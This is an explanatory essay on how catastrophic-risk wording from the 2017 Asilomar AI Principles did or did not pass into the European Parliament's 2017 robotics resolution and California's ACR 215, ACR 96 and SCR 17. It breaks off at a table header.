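# Catastrophic-risk language from the Asilomar AI Principles in government texts, 2017–2023

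## The Asilomar AI Principles and how their language can be traced

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, ran the conference and published the principles. Most of them cover subjects that recur in later lists of AI ethics, such as safety, privacy and shared benefit. The last five cover the longer term, including one on planning for "catastrophic or existential risks" and another on strict control of AI systems that improve themselves.

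Parliaments, expert groups and international organisations later wrote AI principles of their own, and in November 2023 governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England warned of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. The wording of that warning may come from the Asilomar principles, but the governments may also have chosen the same words independently or taken them from a common source. Distinguishing these cases requires a close reading of the principles and an explicit test for whether one text's wording comes from another.

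### The making of the principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began work on the list before the conference. They reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and shortened it by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the invitees and revised the list again. At the conference, small groups discussed the wording, which led to some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for every version, and at least 90% of participants supported each principle on the final list.

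The news site Rappler quoted another description of the first step by the organisers: "We gathered all the reports we could". The principles are therefore partly a compilation, and a phrase they share with a government text may come from an older report that both sets of drafters used.

An attendee who blogs at Slate Star Codex thought most of the draft principles were "generic platitudes", and wrote that reactions at the lunch tables debating them ranged from eye-rolling to near-blows (*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, 2017). The post also helps show who could have carried the wording into government. Most attendees were American or European, and some had good contacts in their own governments, but they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists panellists from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence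 services, and UNICRI, a United Nations institute on crime and justice, alongside Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

After the conference, Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 early endorsements, 880 of them from robotics and AI researchers. The count on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has since reached 5,720. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hassabis, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. Signing committed them to little; in the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers said they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals".

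### What the principles ask

Principles 1 to 5, under the heading "research issues", cover the aims and funding of research, links with policymakers, and cooperation between teams that might otherwise cut corners on safety. Principles 6 to 18, "ethics and values", range from safety and privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons. Principles 19 to 23, "longer-term issues", mostly concern systems far more capable than any that existed in 2017. Nearly all the principles use the word "should", and only three use "must": principle 13, on liberty and privacy, and principles 21 and 22. A later text could keep the subject of principle 21 or 22 but replace "must" with a weaker verb.

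Principle 10, from the middle group, is that the goals and behaviour of "highly autonomous" systems should reliably "align with human values". Making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value is usually called alignment. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that robots will not try to revolt but will "optimize whatever we tell them to do", so the danger is telling them the wrong thing. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, complained to Gizmodo that participants had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values are.

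Principle 16, "Human Control", says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, gave Gizmodo an example from a drive home. Stuck behind a mudslide while Google Maps kept showing a 48-minute trip, Aguirre eventually ignored the app and took another route. The principle is narrower than its title. It covers the decision to delegate a task but does not require anyone to monitor the system afterwards or be able to stop it, which is what later official texts usually mean by human oversight.

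The longer-term group opens with principle 19, on "capability caution". It advises against "strong assumptions" about the upper limits of future AI, because there is "no consensus" on them. It takes no position on whether AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most intellectual work that people can do, or superintelligence, which far exceeds human intellectual ability in nearly every field. Signatories disagreed about the principle. Dan Weld, of the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but told the Future of Life Institute that it seemed to imply that superhuman general AI was coming "very soon", and that this distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, answered in effect that AI safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers always do. Weld's objection is one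 possible reason for governments to leave such language out.

Principle 20 states that advanced AI may bring "a profound change in the history of life" and deserves care and resources to match. *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) compares this change with the use of fire, the invention of agriculture and the industrial revolution. The principle is about the size of the change, whether good or bad.

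Principle 21 names two kinds of risk, catastrophic and existential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity would recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Future of Life Institute's *Our position on AI* (2024) gives AI-enabled biological, nuclear and cyber disasters as examples of catastrophic risk, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, as an example of existential risk. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) similarly reserves "existential" for harms morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Every existential risk is therefore catastrophic, but a government that warns of catastrophe is not necessarily warning of extinction.

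Principle 22 does not forbid recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors in a repeating cycle. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could lead to rapid growth in "quality or quantity". A workshop panel in the days before the conference was titled "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", so the organisers evidently treated the likelihood of such self-improvement as an open question. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described the heads of rival AI companies calling for a slowdown in September 2026 as their systems neared recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, urged countries to press the companies to limit self-improvement "until the research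 to make it safe has been done".

Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This wording allows for the possibility that someone will build it. The institute later took a stricter position, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

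### How much official texts bind

The texts that might have taken up this language differ a great deal in legal force.

| Kind of text | Example | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary resolution | European Parliament on robotics, 2017 | Nothing directly. It records the members' view or asks the executive to act. |
| Expert guidelines | EU expert group on trustworthy AI, 2019 | Nothing. Companies and agencies may follow them if they wish. |
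| Intergovernmental recommendation | OECD principles on AI, 2019 | Governments make a political commitment that no court enforces. |
| Summit declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments make a political commitment, usually in general terms. |
| Statute | US state laws on frontier AI | People and companies have legal duties, often with penalties. |

Everything in the table except the statute is soft law, meaning official principles, recommendations and declarations that are not legally binding. Soft law can still have consequences. For instance, the European Parliament can ask the European Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Lin made a broader case for norms to Gizmodo, saying that the United States had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but had "so far" abided by it for fear of condemnation. A company with soaring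 profits might not care, according to the same article.

Where a phrase appears in a text also matters. Resolutions and statutes often open with recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give reasons without creating a duty. A drafter can easily mention catastrophe in a recital, but putting it in an operative clause requires deciding who must do what about it. Statutes on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) came late, and their sponsors cite present events as well as forecasts. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers pointed to AI agents that had already hacked companies.

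### Four relations to Asilomar

Verbatim adoption is the easiest connection to prove, because the later text reproduces the original sentences and names their source. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) does this for the whole list.

Borrowing is documented only if there is a citation or a drafting record, such as successive drafts, amendments or minutes. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) is a clear case from outside government. It condenses six earlier documents, with 47 principles between them, into five principles for an ethical framework for AI in Europe, and it names Asilomar as one of the six. It discusses Asilomar's warnings about an arms race, self-improvement and capability caution under "non-maleficence", or doing no harm. Francesca Rossi, who sat on the Asilomar organising committee and co-wrote *AI4People*, is a further link between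 the two.

In other cases the wording is similar but no document links the two texts. Under principle 14, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and Floridi and colleagues quote the same words from the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. Eight shared words in a row are unlikely to be chance. But the Partnership announced its tenets in September 2016, four months before the conference, so if one text copied the other, the Asilomar principles copied the tenets. Shorter matches are weaker evidence of copying. A committee of the UK House of Lords wrote in 2018 that AI should serve "the common good", which is also the title of principle 23 and a common phrase in political speech.

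In the loosest relation, a text shares a principle's concern but not its wording. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), more than twenty leaders and ministers declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Principle 16 also concerns human control, but the leaders neither mention Asilomar nor use the principle's language of delegation. Such a resemblance is evidence that a concern was widespread, but not of where anyone got it.

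A text that predates the Asilomar AI Principles cannot have taken its language from them, but a later date does not prove that it did. Records of who took part in a policy process can show only that there was an opportunity to borrow. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), for example, the Future of Life Institute reminded the United Nations of its principles and of its role as "civil society champion for AI" in an earlier UN process. This shows that the institute had access to officials, but not whether they used its words. Even a citation needs checking, because the name "Asilomar" is ambiguous. Biologists met there in 1975 to set limits on genetic engineering, and *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate set of AI principles from another conference there.

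### Principle 21 as a test case

Principle 21 contains the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" and a rule that planning and mitigation be "commensurate with their expected impact". A later drafter could adopt either without the other. The rule is more distinctive than the phrase, which people who study such risks commonly use. Finding the phrase in another text is therefore weak evidence that the drafter took it from Principle 21.

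The expected-impact rule is also harder to apply. Expected impact is ordinarily read as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Interviewed about the principle for Conn's (2017) *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Lin feared that huge harms would "break the formula", and offered a probability of 0.000001 percent as an illustration. Multiplied by the roughly 7.5 billion people then alive, that comes to 75 expected deaths, which the formula can handle. The problem arises when the loss includes the future generations that extinction would prevent, because then even a minute probability can outweigh every ordinary danger. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) defends the idea behind the rule, that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different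 objection, telling Conn that attention should depend on the good it can do and that some large risks allow little progress.

A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a sentence from 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it. All three had been at Asilomar, so judged by its signatories, the sentence has a strong link to the conference. But it cites nothing and expresses the concern of principle 21 in different words, sharing only "risk" and a form of "mitigate" and including no rule about expected impact. *AI4People*, by contrast, names Asilomar as a source, but the warnings it singles out come from principles 18, 19 and 22, so the citation does not show that it borrowed principle 21.

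To show that someone removed language from a text, a researcher needs an earlier draft that contains it and a later one that does not, and preferably an amendment or minutes showing who removed it. Without the earlier draft, the language may be missing because the drafters rejected the idea in conversation, thought it outside their task, or never considered it.

Soares found principle 21 "too vague" and proposed a replacement that mentioned "enormous global accident risks" and "extraordinary care". Conn published his proposal in March 2017, two months after the conference had settled the list, so it was not a discarded draft, though it could be mistaken for one. The Future of Life Institute reports that several principles did have competing versions, but it does not reproduce the rejected versions or identify which principles had them. Its account therefore does not show whether a stronger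 principle 21 failed to reach 90%.

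## The European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2016–2017

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote in a draft resolution on robots that AI might one day put "the survival of the species" in doubt. The Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017 without those words. The early draft, the signed amendments and the final version all survive, and together they provide the evidence needed to prove the removal.

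Most of the resolution is about civil liability, meaning who pays when a robot injures someone or damages something. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had set up a working group on the subject in January 2015, chaired by Delvaux. Her draft also proposed an EU agency for robotics, a register of advanced robots, an ethical charter, and legal status as "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated machines. These were requests to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation.

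### The draft of May 2016

The introduction to Delvaux's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) begins with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, then turns to robot sales, jobs, hacking and privacy. In recital I, Delvaux warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare for this, it could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and therefore perhaps also its capacity to be in charge of its destiny and to survive.

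The recital goes from AI that outperforms people, to loss of control, to extinction. Delvaux hedged every step, with "ultimately", "possibility", "could" and "perhaps". The last step describes an existential risk, though she did not use that term. The condition about preparing matters most for policy, because it makes the forecast a reason for a legislature to act.

The rest of the draft made little use of that reason. Paragraph 4 called for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their outcomes. Paragraph 25 called for a law on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a shorter period than "a few decades". It also called on the Commission to update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016, which was the closest the draft came to an operative clause for recital I. The explanatory statement at the end, where the rapporteur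 (the member who drafts a report) gives the reasoning, does not mention superhuman AI.

Two other recitals concerned the distant future. Recital D raised the prospect of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. Recital L applied Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to designers and producers "until such time, if ever" that robots became self-aware. A footnote reproduced the laws, including the one that forbids a robot to harm humanity.

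### Five amendments to one recital

Members of the Parliament then proposed changes. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October, contains the first 132, and numbers 60 to 64 concern recital I.

| Text | When AI might surpass people | Control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2016 | "within the space of a few decades" | Both at risk "if not prepared for" |
| 60, Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg | Deleted | Deleted |
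| 61, Voss | Unchanged | Deleted |
| 62, Dzhambazki | Unchanged | At risk "at some future point", if "not closely monitored" |
| 63, Marias | Unchanged, but only "to some degree" | Unchanged |
| 64, Delvaux | "in a long-term perspective" | Unchanged |
| Committee text and resolution, 2017 | "in the long-term" | Absent |

Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all from the Parliament's liberal group, proposed deleting the whole recital forecasting that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity. They also proposed deleting the recital on Frankenstein and the Golem, but it was kept. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed keeping the forecast but deleting its possible consequences. His amendment was originally in German, and its English version breaks off mid-sentence after the words "in a manner".

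Angel Dzhambazki, from Bulgaria, kept the whole chain but replaced preparation with monitoring, a weaker demand because a legislature can monitor a technology without deciding anything about it. Notis Marias, from Greece, added only "to some degree", but he expressed more alarm than anyone else in his other amendments. Amendment 45 would have added a recital on the "alienation of human nature" and cited the objections of "Steven Hawking" to AI, and amendment 83 would have changed "potential pitfalls" to pitfalls "for humanity". Neither addition reached the final text.

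In October 2016 Delvaux, the rapporteur, amended her own draft. She removed the timeframe of "a few decades" but kept the warning about control, destiny and the survival of the species.

### How the final wording combines two of them

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) shortens the recital, now letter Q, to a single clause on the possibility that "in the long-term" AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity".

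The committee's sentence is almost exactly what results from combining Voss's and Delvaux's cuts and removing the "in a manner" that Voss's leaves dangling. Voss's amendment alone would have kept "a few decades", and Delvaux's alone would have kept the threat to control and survival. The sentence looks like a compromise, since Parliament's committees often merge rival amendments before they vote, but the report does not identify who negotiated it. Of the seven members behind the five amendments, only Delvaux and Dzhambazki are listed as present for the final committee vote, so the committee adopted Voss's cut in his absence. It is not known whether Delvaux agreed to drop the warning in exchange for something else or was overruled.

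The remaining text is hardly a warning. A reader could take it as good news, since it does not indicate that AI more capable than people would be a problem. Without the condition about preparing, it also no longer gives the Parliament a reason to act.

The plenary kept the recital's wording in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on 16 February. Only its letter changed, from Q to P, because the plenary removed an earlier recital on job losses and a possible tax on robots' work. Reda (2017), who had sat on the committee that shortened the recital, also highlighted jobs and taxes on the day of the plenary debate. *Ensuring people's self-determination in the age of robotics and artificial intelligence* picked out a call to discuss new employment models and whether tax and social systems could last.

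Sources give two different counts of the plenary vote. An official European Parliament summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, while press reports gave 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. A simple misprint is unlikely because all three figures differ. The counts may come from separate roll calls on the same day, for instance one on part of the text and one on the whole. Parliament's summary presents its count as the vote that adopted the resolution, so that count is the better one to cite until someone checks it against the roll-call minutes. In both counts, members voting in favour outnumbered those against by more than three to one.

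### The missing explanation

The committee's papers contain no explanation for the cut. Amendments 60 to 64 include no justifications, and the committee's report reprints the draft's explanatory statement, which did not discuss the recital. Six other committees sent opinions, but none discussed the prospect of AI surpassing human intellect. The plenary debate took place a month after the committee had settled the wording, so anything members said there about the cut would have defended or criticised a decision already made.

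Delvaux's public remarks show what she focused on but do not explain the change. In an early interview with EU Reporter about the working group, she listed vacuum cleaners, surgical robots, drones and cars among its subjects, and called androids "our last concern". In Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), published less than three weeks before the date on the amendments, she talked about competitiveness and bringing industry back to Europe. After the committee vote, she expressed a much milder form of the concern about control, telling reporters that the aim was to ensure that robots "are and will remain in the service of humans".

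There is some indirect evidence of why the liberals had asked for complete deletion. In December 2017, ten months after the plenary vote, their group leader, Verhofstadt (2017), described the idea that our technological creations might turn on us as a "paranoid fantasy". His article cannot establish why three members signed an amendment in October 2016, but it does show that the view was respectable in their group.

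The Legal Affairs Committee had also commissioned a study from Nathalie Nevejans, a lawyer at the Université d'Artois, who finished it in the month of the amendments. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) cited recital I and called the importance of humanity keeping control of its creations "worth reiterating". But Nevejans also thought that Western fear of robots, fed by old stories and some of the media, could hold back the industry, and so recommended dropping the term "smart robot". This second argument could have supported shortening the recital, though no member is on record as having used it.

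Nevejans criticized recital L more sharply. She thought the draft was "wrong" to bring in robot consciousness and Asimov's laws, which Asimov had written as a literary device and left vague for the sake of his plots. The final resolution keeps the reference to Asimov but drops the one to self-aware robots. It also drops "virtually unbounded prosperity", which Delvaux, Marias and Dzhambazki had each proposed to delete. The committee thus removed both the most hopeful long-range forecast in the draft and the most frightening one, which fits a general dislike of speculation at least as well as a particular objection to talk of extinction.

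### What survived elsewhere

The resolution dropped the long-term danger from the recital but added long-term risks to an operative paragraph. Delvaux's draft had called for short-term verification. In paragraph 7 of the resolution, Parliament instead asks the Commission and the member states to encourage studies of the "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of the two technologies. The paragraph does not name any of the risks, so a research programme on pensions or on emotional attachment to care robots would satisfy it as well as one on loss of control.

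Paragraph 7's call for a "structured public dialogue" repeats the employment committee's opinion of November 2016, and its request for more money for SPARC, an EU-funded robotics programme, comes from the industry committee's opinion, which Kallas drafted. The paragraph's words on long-term risks are in neither the draft nor any of the six opinions, so the Legal Affairs Committee must have added them during its own work, at the latest by the vote of 12 January.

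Recital G began as Dzhambazki's amendment 22, which proposed a new recital on the long-term trend towards autonomous machines, their economic advantages and "a variety of concerns" about their effects on society. The committee accepted it with one change, replacing the machines' capacity "to think" with the capacity "to be trained".

Paragraph 3 of the resolution also calls for human control over intelligent machines "at all times". The more concrete provisions are in the annexed Charter on Robotics, which the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit helped to draw up. Under its "licence" for designers, they should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", so far as these are consistent with "reasonable design objectives". The charter also describes a reversibility model that gives a robot information on which of its actions can be undone and how, so that a user can undo one or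 more steps. Under the licence, an engineer may not deploy a robot without safeguarding "the safety, efficacy and reversibility" of its operation.

The charter is more specific about stopping a machine than the Asilomar principle on human control, which covers only the decision to delegate. The charter has little legal force, since the preamble to its code of conduct describes the code as voluntary and the Parliament asked the Commission only to take the charter into account when proposing legislation. The kill switches and the passage on reversibility were already in the draft of May 2016, alongside the original recital I, so they did not replace the dropped warning.

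The resolution dropped two other long-range passages. Paragraph 25 of the draft had requested a new law for when robots exceeded the foreseeable degree of autonomy. Its successor, paragraph 51, keeps only the horizon of 10 to 15 years. The second passage came from an opinion that the civil liberties committee had adopted by 47 votes to 0, with 2 abstentions. The committee wanted systems capable of "self-learning or even evolving to self-modify" to be subject to robust principles, for example that a robot must obey a human being and remain under human control. The resolution retains "self-learning", in the recital on Asimov's laws, but omits self-modification.

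That opinion is the closest any of the Parliament's committees came to the subject of Asilomar principle 22, which covers systems that improve or copy themselves. A system that modifies itself does not necessarily improve itself, let alone repeatedly, so the two texts overlap only partly. The opinion also dates from 17 November 2016, before the Asilomar conference.

### Dates and likely sources

Delvaux's draft preceded the Asilomar conference by seven months, and the amendments preceded it by more than two months. The warning in recital I therefore cannot have come from the Asilomar principles. The committee adopted the shorter recital P, which omits the warning, in the same month as the conference. But the wording of recital P came from the draft and the two amendments, all written in 2016, so the conference does not explain the omission either.

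The Parliament's draft could in principle have influenced the Asilomar principles, since it was already public and the conference organisers began by collecting existing reports on AI. No document shows that they used it, and the two texts do not share the relevant wording. The draft does not contain the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks", and principle 21 does not mention control or the survival of the species.

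Delvaux cited no source for the recital. Her explanatory statement mentions only that the working group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds". The best contemporary guide to the recital's origin is Nevejans, who connected recital I with public warnings about AI by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015. In December 2014, for example, Hawking told the BBC that AI, once developed, would start redesigning itself "at an ever increasing rate" (Dowe, 2014). Marias's amendment shows that at least one member of the Parliament had Hawking in mind. But Nevejans was an outsider interpreting the draft five months after its date, and Hawking's remark is about machines redesigning themselves, which the recital does not mention.

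Nevejans also discussed the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 essay "Why the future doesn't need us", which argued that highly capable robots put humankind at risk of extinction and that research in the most dangerous fields should stop. Nevejans preferred regulation to a ban, and proposed that the new EU agency identify which fields of research were dangerous to humanity. Her example was self-replicating robots, especially very small ones, which would need "strict external control". Principle 22, which came soon after, said that self-replicating systems should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The wording is similar, but self-replicating machines had been a standard worry since Joy's essay, and both texts could have taken the idea from it.

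The phrase "control its own creation" may have an older source in the stories that open Delvaux's draft. Nevejans observed that in such stories, nineteenth- and twentieth-century writers had retold the ancient myths to show what happens when humanity loses control over its creations.

The most plausible connection with Asilomar is through Hawking and Musk, who had both been warning about AI in the years before Delvaux wrote the Parliament's draft and who both later signed the principles. If so, the draft, which came first, and the Asilomar list both came out of the same public debate.

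### The Commission's reply and later resolutions

The Commission first responded to the committee's report in a speech at a seminar in the Parliament. In the speech, which is introduced in the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), the Commission welcomed the initiative, saying that it "comes at the right time" and raised important questions for the EU. The Commission's formal response followed the plenary vote and is listed as document SP(2017)310 in the procedure file on Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work. Recital P contained no request, so the Commission could answer every request in the resolution without taking a position on AI that surpasses people.

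The European Commission never proposed the robotics directive that the Parliament had asked for. In 2022 it proposed a narrower directive on liability for AI, which it withdrew in 2025.

In 2017 the Parliament had recorded the possibility of superintelligence without comment. It returned to the subject in May 2022, in a resolution on AI in a digital age, and did not repeat recital P. Members described general AI and superintelligence as hypothetical concepts behind many of the fears about AI, and noted doubts about whether anyone could build such systems with current technology.

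## California's endorsement of the Asilomar principles, 2018 and 2023

The California Legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215), eighteen months after the European Parliament adopted its robotics resolution without the warning about human survival. ACR 215 reproduces all 23 principles, including the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks", and no member of either house voted against it. The phrase certainly came from Asilomar, but it is much less clear that legislators cared about it, because they endorsed the list as a whole and the follow-up bill dealt with privacy, bias and the state's own use of AI.

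### How ACR 215 passed

Kevin Kiley, a Republican Assembly member from Granite Bay, introduced the resolution on 5 April 2018. According to the California Legislature's record, the Assembly's privacy committee approved it by 10 votes to 0 on 19 June, and the full Assembly adopted it on 25 June. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 5 votes to 0 on 14 August, with two members not voting, and the full Senate adopted it by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August. The resolution was filed with the Secretary of State on 7 September.

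Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors, in an Assembly of 80 seats. The only versions of the text it lists are those introduced, passed and filed. None is marked as amended, so legislators did not remove the language about danger, as Axel Voss had done in Brussels. But a member who disliked principle 21 would have had to amend or oppose a resolution that almost every other member had sponsored and that required no spending.

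Nick-Kearney, in *Kiley*, reported Kiley's reasons for the resolution. Kiley expected advances in AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and thought the Legislature had so far looked at the subject only narrowly. He described the resolution as a way to begin the exchange between researchers and policymakers that Principle 3 calls for. He also stressed that the principles' signatories included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. The early backers were the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which work on extreme risks from AI. Kiley himself spoke of AI that was safe, consistent with human values and of the greatest benefit to people.

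### What the resolution does

ACR 215 is a concurrent resolution, which states a shared position of the California Legislature's two houses. It does not change the law or go to the governor for signature. The final text has two operative clauses. In the first, the Legislature supports the principles as "guiding values" for building AI and for making public policy about it. In the second, it directs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to the author. The resolution does not assign any agency a task or provide any money.

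The principles are in a recital, between one about the Asilomar conference and one about the number of signatories, so the "must" in principle 21 is a quotation and binds nobody. In the recitals it wrote itself, the Legislature used milder language and did not mention catastrophe. It predicted that AI would disrupt healthcare, law, finance, manufacturing and education, and that AI could greatly improve well-being if developers ensure "security, reliability, and consonance with human values".

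The Future of Life Institute announced the vote under a headline about the "State of California", although the governor had no part in the vote. The institute acknowledged in the announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley, also in the announcement, praised the resolution for recognising shared values in AI research, development and "long-term planning", and for reinforcing California's competitive edge. "Long-term planning" was the closest he came in public to mentioning the longer-term principles.

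### The hearings

Legislators considered ACR 215 four times. The California Legislature's list of recordings gives 20 minutes for the Assembly committee, 6 for the Assembly floor, 31 for the Senate committee and 5 for the Senate floor. The written history contains only dates and votes, so it does not show whether anyone discussed catastrophic risk, self-improvement or superintelligence. Open States lists no committee analysis for the resolution.

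The institute probably had a chance to raise these subjects. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, reported that Jessica Cussins, who worked on AI policy for the institute, had testified that month at a Senate committee hearing in Sacramento. The newsletter does not name the bill, but the Judiciary Committee heard ACR 215 on 14 August, so that is the most likely hearing. In the institute's announcement two weeks later, Cussins spoke of "dangerous race dynamics" and the need for trust, security and the common good. Race dynamics are the concern of principle 5, on cutting corners, and the common good is the title of principle 23.

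The Assembly committee's interests at the time are better documented, because its staff wrote a background paper for a joint hearing on AI in March 2018. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Identifying the Promises and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers bias, loss of privacy, unemployment and what AI might look like in five or ten years. It mentions artificial general intelligence in a footnote, as "not-yet existent software". Its only mention of disaster is a remark that films often portray AI as a "robot apocalypse". Three months after the hearing, the committee unanimously approved the Asilomar principles, which include existential risk.

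### Kiley's follow-up in 2019

The legislation that Kiley built on his resolution, ACR 215, is a better test of what the endorsement meant. In Techwire's *Kiley*, published after his re-election in November 2018, he said he hoped to move forward from the resolution and named three senators who had been receptive to the principles. He also noted that the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had mentioned the resolution in its new report on AI.

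Kiley then introduced AB 459, a bill he said "builds on ACR 215". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *State government* (2019), a commission to be created by a separate bill, AB 976, would have until November 2020 to recommend minimum standards for state agencies' use of AI. The standards had to cover human responsibility for AI tools, appeals against their decisions, security, privacy, job losses and bias. They also had to include monitoring for "unforeseen consequences", the only item broad enough to cover a catastrophe. But AB 459 was about software that state agencies use, not the far more capable systems that principles 19 to 23 address.

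The institute behind principle 21 did not ask for that principle in the follow-up, so California's politicians were not alone in leaving out its main concern. In its letter supporting AB 976, the institute suggested that the commission develop standards on accountability, safety and security, privacy, job displacement and bias. The committee's staff remarked that this was "precisely what this bill does". The institute may have judged that catastrophic risk was a poor fit for a bill on state services, or that a modest request had a better chance.

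### The second attempt, ACR 96

On 12 June 2023, Josh Hoover, another Republican Assembly member, introduced ACR 96, a resolution almost identical to ACR 215. AI researchers and company heads had published their one-sentence statement on extinction less than two weeks earlier. The main change from ACR 215 is the count of signatories, now 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The institute's page still shows the same total, 5,720, so people had evidently stopped signing by June 2023.

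The privacy committee approved ACR 96 by 10 votes to 0 on 11 July. In her analysis for that hearing, published by the California Legislature, committee consultant Julie Salley listed fears about AI ranging from job losses and surveillance to "the end of the human race". She quoted the extinction statement in full, then wrote that ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. One page earlier, she had reprinted principle 21, which names existential risks.

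Salley may have meant only that the resolution did not mention the new statement or use the word "extinction", which would be correct. But the rest of her analysis suggests that she read the principles as a code of ethics for present-day technology. She recommended them for decisions about facial recognition, licence-plate readers, social media algorithms and automated decision tools. She also wrote that they were meant to put people's well-being ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 principles mentions profits. Hoover's statement listed safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. In the summer when extinction was most prominent in AI news, neither Hoover nor Salley used the one principle that addressed it.

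The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023, as part of the consent calendar, which is for measures that no member wants to debate. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August, and its legislative history lists no later action.

ACR 96 failed, though one source lists it as enacted. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gives an enactment date of 30 November 2024 in its entry *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The California Legislature's bill history, as reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters, marks the resolution "Failed". Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records no action after the referral and holds only the text as introduced, whereas for ACR 215 it also has the passed and filed versions. As a resolution of both houses, ACR 96 could not have passed without the Senate. AGORA's date is the day California's two-year session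 ended and unfinished measures lapsed, so someone or some program probably recorded the end of the measure as its enactment.

No document explains why the Senate let the 2023 measure lapse. Nobody had registered support or opposition. The Senate may have seen no need to repeat the 2018 endorsement, or may have lost interest.

### The resolution that did pass in 2023

Another resolution on AI principles, Senator Bill Dodd's Senate Concurrent Resolution 17 (SCR 17), took effect on 23 August 2023, the day ACR 96 went to the Judiciary Committee. In the resolution, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), both houses of the California Legislature affirm their commitment to President Biden's "vision for safe AI" and to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. The Senate passed SCR 17 by 33 votes to 0, and Government Technology reported a unanimous voice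 vote in the Assembly.

| | ACR 215 (2018) | ACR 96 (2023) | SCR 17 (2023) |
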